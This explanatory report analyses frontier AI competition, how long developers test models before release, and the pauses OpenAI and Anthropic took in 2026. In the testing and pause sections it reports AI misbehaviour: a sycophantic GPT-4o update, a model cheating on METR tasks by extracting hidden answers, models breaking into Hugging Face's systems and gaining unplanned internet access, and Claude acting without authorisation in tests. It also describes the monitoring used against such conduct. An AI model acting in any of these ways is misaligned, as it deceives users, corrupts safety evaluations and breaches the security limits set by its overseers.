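Releasing a product first doesn't decide who leads the market either. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In December 2026, Raschka found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model. Starting four months later clearly didn't stop Anthropic from competing, though a single case doesn't show that late entrants usually do well.

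### When the followers slow down too

A leader's delay may also delay its followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could stay close to them. They can invent better methods, copy published or leaked ones, or train on answers from the leaders' models (distillation). Only inventing better methods would let them overtake the leaders, while the other approaches mainly help them catch up.

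Others can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Distillation might let a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing, though Epoch considers the evidence patchy and doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold difference in computing.

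A follower can't train on the answers of a model that it can't use. If a share m of its progress depends on what the leader releases, a leader that is d months late loses only

lead lost = d × (1 − m)

If m is one half (an invented figure), a three-month delay shortens the lead by a month and a half. *America First* makes this argument about national policy, and calls it very plausible that coordinated slowing of American AI would also slow open models elsewhere. It adds that companies could release capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much.

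This helps only against followers that depend on the leader. A rival with its own frontier model and research has a much lower m, and might benefit from the three months.

### Does a lead in computing make time cheap?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to slow down. Parrack attributes that advantage mainly to having about nine times the computing power, and much less to being a few months ahead in research. "Pacing" here means running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, for example by limiting how much computing power companies use for research.

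In this argument, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so Parrack estimates that the American developer can do research about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) when their models are equally capable. If it gives up three months of its lead for safety work, it could regain them in a little over three months at full speed. Or it could match the Chinese developer's pace with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

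Pacing might not cause even that much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace could prevent some problems like these. Slower research would also give American companies more time to protect their models from theft. A country that can steal a model's weights can erase a lead of several months almost at once, however quickly the leader works.

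The nation with more computing power can also run more AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If one American developer uses the same amount for research, the United States still has 8.5 units for other uses against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

Wang puts the ratio at about seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten in 2025. The difference is too small to change the argument. According to the summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the Astral Codex Ten essay also argued that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. Like a compute share, that figure doesn't include any delay.

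If American developers really did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown by nearly a month every month. But according to Epoch's figures, Chinese models have stayed four to 14 months behind since 2023. Copying and distillation could explain this, as could a smaller American computing advantage in the past. In either case, regaining lost months might take longer than the simple calculation suggests.

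Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing and the United States couldn't. If the United States has nine times as much computing as China, it doesn't follow that any one American company does. China's share of the world total would be at most 10%. OpenAI had an estimated 10–15% at the end of 2025, which is reassuring because it's at least as much as China's share, but the company would no longer have 3.5 times as much as its competitor.

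Another objection is that export controls on chips could fail while the United States is going slowly. Strange Loop Canon summarises Astral Codex Ten as saying that the American computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times, depending on export policy. By the square-root rule, an advantage of 1.7 times makes research only about 1.3 times as fast, so lost months would take three times as long to recover as with the 1.9 estimate. Anthropic also treats computing as decisive in its two scenarios for 2028, and China catches up in the one where American policymakers leave gaps in the controls.

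The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pass it by accident. This is plausible because estimates of the gap range from four to nine months and the newest models may be private. More computing should help the United States recover, unless Brose is right that better AI speeds up research more than extra chips do. Epoch's essay says AI help with research could soon widen the gap between developers, but it assumes that those with the most computing will benefit, because they can run more of the best models.

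Parrack's case is about countries, and most of it doesn't apply to two American developers with similar computing power, since neither has a ninefold advantage over the other. If one takes an extra month to work on alignment, the other can use that month to get ahead, unless the same rule slows both.

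## How much time do developers allow for testing before release?

A developer with a short lead may be tempted to shorten testing, because customers could already be paying for the finished model. According to published figures, outside testers have had from three working days to more than five weeks with a new model. Much less is public about how long developers' own staff spend on testing.

### From a finished model to a launch

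OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran at the time on new versions of its ChatGPT models. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model to catch faults the automated tests might miss. Safety tests mainly checked whether a malicious user could get direct help causing harm, and a failure could block the launch.

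OpenAI also tested whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and had staff and outsiders try to make these models behave harmfully (red teaming). Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

Some of these tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. To test tendencies, Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts its Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's wider alignment testing now also includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

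If the tests reveal a serious fault, the developer corrects the model and tests it again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes this loop in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable adds safeguards, then identifies and analyses the risks again before deciding whether to go ahead. It needn't repeat earlier assessments that still hold. The last column here is a rough guide to what that means in practice, not any company's policy.

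| Step | Who does the work | After a change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Computers, once people have written the tests | Run them all again |
| Hands-on checks | The developer's experts | Repeat for any behaviour that may have changed |
| Red teaming | Mostly people | Retry the attacks that worked and look for new ones |
| Outside evaluation | People at another organisation | Repeat if the change could alter the conclusion |
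| Trial with a few users | Users | Repeat if users would notice the change |

The total time depends heavily on how often the model fails:

testing time = first round + failures × (correction + retest)

Suppose the first round of testing takes 15 days, each correction takes four and each retest takes five (all invented figures). A model that passes the first round needs 15 days, while one that fails twice before passing needs 33. Testing therefore takes longest when it finds problems, which makes it harder for a developer to keep to a launch date it has already chosen.

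Developers can save time by giving testers an early version while training continues. METR (2026) made its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 from an early snapshot on 23 September, 47 days before the release. However, later training may change the model in ways the testers never see.

Testing may also delay a model's release to customers without delaying the developer's own use of it. According to a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside testers finished evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. xAI reported finishing its outside tests before wide internal deployment.

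### From months to days?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people, either staff or outside testers, said they were given "just days" to evaluate new models, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and attributes the rush to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk.

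OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations had become shorter because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

Dates from other documents complicate the picture. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods stated by evaluators and in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. miclchen compiled the list with Claude and spot-checked it. The two rows for September 2026 come from METR's own summaries.

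| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | Early March to late June |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
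| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
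| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The first row isn't really comparable with the rest. Its seven months cover the whole testing programme for GPT-4, while METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 cover only one organisation's part in that model's testing. Outside experts were recruited for GPT-4 from August 2022, but OpenAI's system card doesn't include how long any of them had the model.

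The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, but red teamers tested successive versions of the model for nearly four months. Both can be true if the week covered only OpenAI's own final tests. About six weeks of the red teaming came after the 13 May launch, too late to affect the decision to release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on GPT-4o to 7 August, 86 days after the launch.

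From o1-preview onwards, testing periods vary without a clear trend. METR published its report on o3 six days after the Financial Times story, and had worked on it for about three weeks. That is far less than six months but more than "just days", though other testers may well have had less time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI.

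miclchen warns that outsiders tested many other models for periods that nobody has made public, so the list may not be representative.

### Days on the calendar and hours of work

A tester who receives a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red teaming. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to correct the model, retest it or postpone the launch.

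The amount of work also depends on how many people take part. Ten testers working for three days do as much work as two testers working for 15, and the larger team can try more attacks at once. The smaller team can read its first results, think of a better experiment and run that too, which is hard to do in three days with any number of people. Microsoft's red team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, so its effort was much larger than that of a typical outside tester. (Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it wasn't an independent tester.)

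OpenAI's reply about automation is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score. A developer can run thousands of them in parallel, so a test suite that once took weeks could take a day without becoming less thorough. But hands-on checks and red teaming still take people's time, and OpenAI did not say how much of the reduction came from each kind of test.

### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, which it had already updated several times since launch, and withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Unusually, OpenAI then published a detailed account of its testing.

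The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

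Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on its testers' impressions alone. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

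The release and withdrawal took less than a week.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it, then monitored early use for two days |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophancy clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had settled on this goal well before the launch, but had not added a check for sycophancy to its release process.

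Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to that process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase for some releases, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

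Another week of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good scores, because none of them measured sycophancy. More hands-on testing might have helped testers identify specifically what felt "slightly off". The trial phase adds calendar time, while a new automated test adds hardly any. The new grounds for blocking a launch may add the most, because each time OpenAI uses them it has to correct the model and test it again.

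### What the rules require

The EU's code is unusual in giving a number. According to the European Commission (2025), teams that evaluate a model for severe risks should have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods. The same standard applies to outside evaluators, whom developers have to use unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code is voluntary and, as Georgetown University's CSET explains, is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

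Twenty business days is about four weeks, twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 and nearly seven times what the UK institute had with Opus 4.6. The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, and they include designing the tests, which evaluators can do before they receive the model. The shorter testing periods therefore don't prove that Anthropic fell short of the code.

Four weeks of testing is long compared with the gap between releases. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. If development had to stop during testing, four weeks would take up two-thirds of the shorter gap and almost half of the longer one. In practice, a developer can train its next model while others test the current one, and some testing can start before training ends.

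The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several proposals in Congress go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the commerce committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

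*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three detailed bills that existed by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
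| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe sets a minimum number of days for testing. The delay would depend on when the testers could start. Evaluators who already work inside a company can begin before the model is finished, but a regulator that waits for a complete application delays the release by the full length of its review. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company used a model internally, so a slow review could hold up research as well as sales.

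Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every 42 to 60 days could release nine to 13 more in that time. The White House is moving faster on safety audits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Amodei makes testing and auditing one of the five principles of the legislation he proposes. In Parekh's summary, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants this to follow a defined administrative process. A developer may find it easier to plan a launch around a predictable four-week review than around one that could take anything from a week to three months.

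### Is a shorter test a worse one?

GPT-4 provides some of the best evidence that the testing period can be too short. According to JikGuard, testers told the Financial Times that they found concerning capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a test of a week or even 20 business days could have missed them. But those testers were learning to evaluate a new kind of model, and the next team can start with the methods they developed.

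Evaluators given too little time can also fail to reach any conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

In other cases, evaluators lacked good tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5, it used a minimal set of tasks meant to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model did too well for the tasks to set that limit, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. Developing them takes someone weeks or months, but they can do it before the model exists. Keeping tests hard enough may also become more difficult, since METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues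 (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Spending more time on the same tasks would not have solved METR's main problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol either. METR (2026) had good access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was measuring the length of task, based on how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the result was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

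Information from the developer can partly make up for a short test. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented it with its own tests during the 10 business days. This saves time, but the conclusion depends on the developer's information being complete and accurate.

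A model that differs little from its predecessor also needs less testing. METR had already judged that modest further development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to create certain severe risks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it had to assess whether the improvement was that modest. Two weeks for that narrower question isn't obviously worse than three for GPT-5. The argument weakens if small changes add up, or if a change has larger effects than intended, as with the April update to GPT-4o, which was supposed to be subtle.

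METR has also done some work that isn't tied to release dates. Its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic used far more internal information than its 10-day evaluations did, and was part of a risk assessment that ran from August to October 2026. An evaluator on that schedule can spend months on a question without delaying a model's release.

Some evidence becomes available only after release, however long a developer tests beforehand. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, and agreed with the conclusion. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. But a developer has to accept the risk of release to get this evidence, and one that lets people download its model can't withdraw it in a day, the way OpenAI withdrew its update.

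A limited release is one compromise. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and planned general access in the following weeks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Most customers had to wait, but the partners could use the model and report faults immediately.

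## When have developers held back a model or paused, and how did they justify the cost?

A developer's losses from waiting depend on what it holds back. If it delays a release, it loses sales, but its own researchers can keep using the finished model. If it delays a training run, its next model arrives later, but it keeps earning money from its existing products. If it delays internal use, its researchers have to work with an older model, and that loss grows as AI does more research.

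Delays to training are sometimes reported as delays to release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, when the model was still months away from reaching any customer.

| Developer and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
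|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | About six months | Uncertain safety, and reluctance to start a race |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of an open-weight model | About three weeks | More safety tests |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos | About three and a half months before a similar model came out | The model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised actions during tests |
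| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A break-in by its models, and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's unplanned internet access |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Safety concerns |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

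### Releases that developers withheld

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties. Anthropic was also reluctant to start a race. In the meantime, it used the model for safety research. When it launched Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

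Without the delay, Claude would have come out around September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. So Anthropic probably gave up the chance to be first in a new market, and the race began anyway. The company later recovered and led the field, but nobody knows how much more it would have earned by going first.

It is also hard to tell how much the six months improved safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that slowing AI down made little sense as recently as 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so a month of delay should be more useful now than it was then. His argument doesn't affect the other reason for holding Claude back, which was to avoid speeding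 up everyone else.

In 2025, OpenAI twice delayed a model that anyone would be able to download. It first moved the release from June to later in the summer to improve the product, saying that its researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July, the week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that a company can't take back a model's weights once they are public. His announcement didn't mention competitors, although Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2 the same day. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

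An open-weight model has to pass all its checks before launch, so three weeks of extra testing add more protection than they would for ChatGPT, which OpenAI can correct after release.

In spring 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the public because it decided that a release would cause too much harm. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, the model could break into almost any computer and had already found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

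It didn't keep the model from its own staff. Commenters on a forum post by joanv note that Anthropic made Mythos available for internal use on 24 February, after an alignment assessment that apparently took about 24 hours. Customers first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, in June. Quartz (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with classifiers to block answers in areas such as cybersecurity, and that outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards without finding a method that worked universally. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer of these restrictions, only to organisations it had vetted. (Within days of the launch, a government order shut both models down, but that was not Anthropic's decision.)

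For about three and a half months, Anthropic's researchers could use a model that most of its customers couldn't buy. Anthropic lost sales during that time but could still use the model for research, which matters more than sales if a race depends on using AI to build better AI.

Anthropic has kept other models entirely to itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two from the company's August 2026 report. One is broadly similar to Mythos 5. The other is somewhat more capable, and Anthropic plans to use it only internally. A rival that judged Anthropic's progress by its releases would underestimate it.

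Amodei gives two further examples from 2026. In passages quoted by CyberScoop, he writes that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. He writes that it also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. He calls these delays costly but doesn't say how long they lasted or how much they cost.

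OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale and so popular that OpenAI had run short of computing capacity. Customers could keep using that version, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that the improvement would have brought. A company that cancelled its first or only product would lose far more.

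### OpenAI's two training pauses

In the summer of 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work on the model and slowing its development.

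OpenAI describes its slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August.

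OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from one another, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job.

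The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used for whatever it watches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't bill customers for it. OpenAI was partly trading computing for time, because accepting a permanent increase in computing let it restart runs that it would otherwise have had to keep on hold.

OpenAI's post acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures and didn't mention rivals. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that at a staff meeting a few weeks later, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with other leading developers, though an agreement might be difficult to reach. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the shift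 towards safety would have a cost, but one worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after announcing that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The August pause may have delayed the launch, but not by much more than a month.

The next pause came soon afterwards, from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also had to restart internal use of its most advanced systems, so researchers had lost the help of their best models as well as training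 time. Frontier training now runs without internet access.

A second incident so soon after the first suggests that the two-week pause in August wasn't long enough to secure everything. A longer pause might have prevented the second incident, but so might using those two weeks to look for configuration errors.

### Anthropic's pauses

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. On 1 September, it said it had since paused some of its work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own evaluations.

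Anthropic also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks and tools that a model practises with. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company used the time to build a classifier for those environments, designed so that training wouldn't give the model a reason to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had restarted by the time of the announcement, but some environments still needed manual review and others needed a better version of the classifier.

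Both companies had a practical reason to pause reinforcement learning in particular. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both considered their training environments part of the problem. A model that can earn its reward by cheating may learn to cheat, and more training in the same environment could make the cheating worse. Continuing to train may therefore save less time than it seems to, because the developer may have to undo some of what the model learns.

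Anthropic's delay to pretraining was different, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment before training the next generation. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial". He argues that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12–23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

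The six-week estimate assumes that the rival loses no time. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about three and a half weeks. If each company's next model were delayed by the full time that company paused, Anthropic would lose about two and a half weeks to OpenAI. The real figure could be quite different, because the companies paused different stages of development.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. Other news could have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

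### How work during a pause lowers its cost

A two-week pause in training can delay the next model by less than two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during its August pause.

If the paused team brings forward work that it would have had to do later, it gets some of the time back:

delay to the model = length of pause − later work done early

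In a hypothetical case, a team pauses a run for 14 days and spends six of them on security checks it had planned for after the run. The model is then eight days late. If the team spends all 14 days on unscheduled checks, the model is 14 days late. Doing the planned checks early saves six days only if they would otherwise have delayed the release.

A pause needn't waste computing power either. In September, Siddiqui reports, OpenAI was so short of it that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position could use the chips from a paused training run to serve customers, if the chips are suitable and it can reassign them quickly. The pause would still delay the next model, but some revenue from existing models would make up for it.

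Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that other research and development continues, which is the main reason the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. But Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety work. These people would otherwise have spent the six weeks improving capabilities, so the pause slows capabilities work and advances safety work more than a delay to pretraining alone would.

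The same reasoning applies to the about 150 product engineers whom Anthropic began moving to security in April. Nolan mentions them alongside the training pause, but their product work could have been delayed for months without anyone calling it a pause.

A delay can also hold up safety work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first so that this work, including research on how to align Astra, could restart before the rest.

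### What if a rival doesn't wait?

Safety policies usually require a developer to have certain safeguards before it trains or releases a dangerous model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to wait. A rival might not wait, and the two best-known policies both have provisions for that case.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

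The clause doesn't mention time, but dropping a safeguard requirement saves the time needed to meet it. If a safeguard would take OpenAI four months to build and a rival launches without one, OpenAI could save three months by settling for a weaker safeguard that takes one month. OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, so how far it can relax them depends on what the rival did. Several developers with the same clause could each relax a little in response to the least careful company without violating their policies.

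The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, committed the company to having safeguards in place before its models passed certain capability thresholds. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

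Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, drops the general promise to stop until safeguards are ready. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still says it will delay development when it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

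The delay of November 2026 fits this wording, since Anthropic then had the highest-scoring public model. The condition makes sense for a single company, because a leader can delay by as much as its lead without falling behind. It works less well if several companies adopt it. If two developers are a few weeks apart and keep their best models private, each may sincerely believe the other is ahead, and then neither has to delay.

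A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a hypothetical example. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and 60% when someone else does, stopping would lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

That argument counts against stopping for good, but not necessarily against a delay. Suppose that Anthropic would otherwise be certain to finish first, and that an extra delay would raise its own chance of success from 80% to 82%. Let x be the chance that the delay lets a rival win. The delay breaks even when

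0.82(1 − x) + 0.60x = 0.80

which gives x ≈ 9%. If the delay creates a smaller chance than that of losing the lead, it is worth taking. The 82% is invented, and the commenter's two percentages were only illustrations, but even on these terms the best choice may be to wait for a while.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI built by others (quoted in Willison, 2026). On this view, a pause would delay those defences too. But he also says that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that it seems absurd, given the stakes, to race ahead no matter what.

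If every leading developer agreed to delay at once, they would avoid most of the problem. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, though he adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In a letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

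### Do voluntary delays go far enough?

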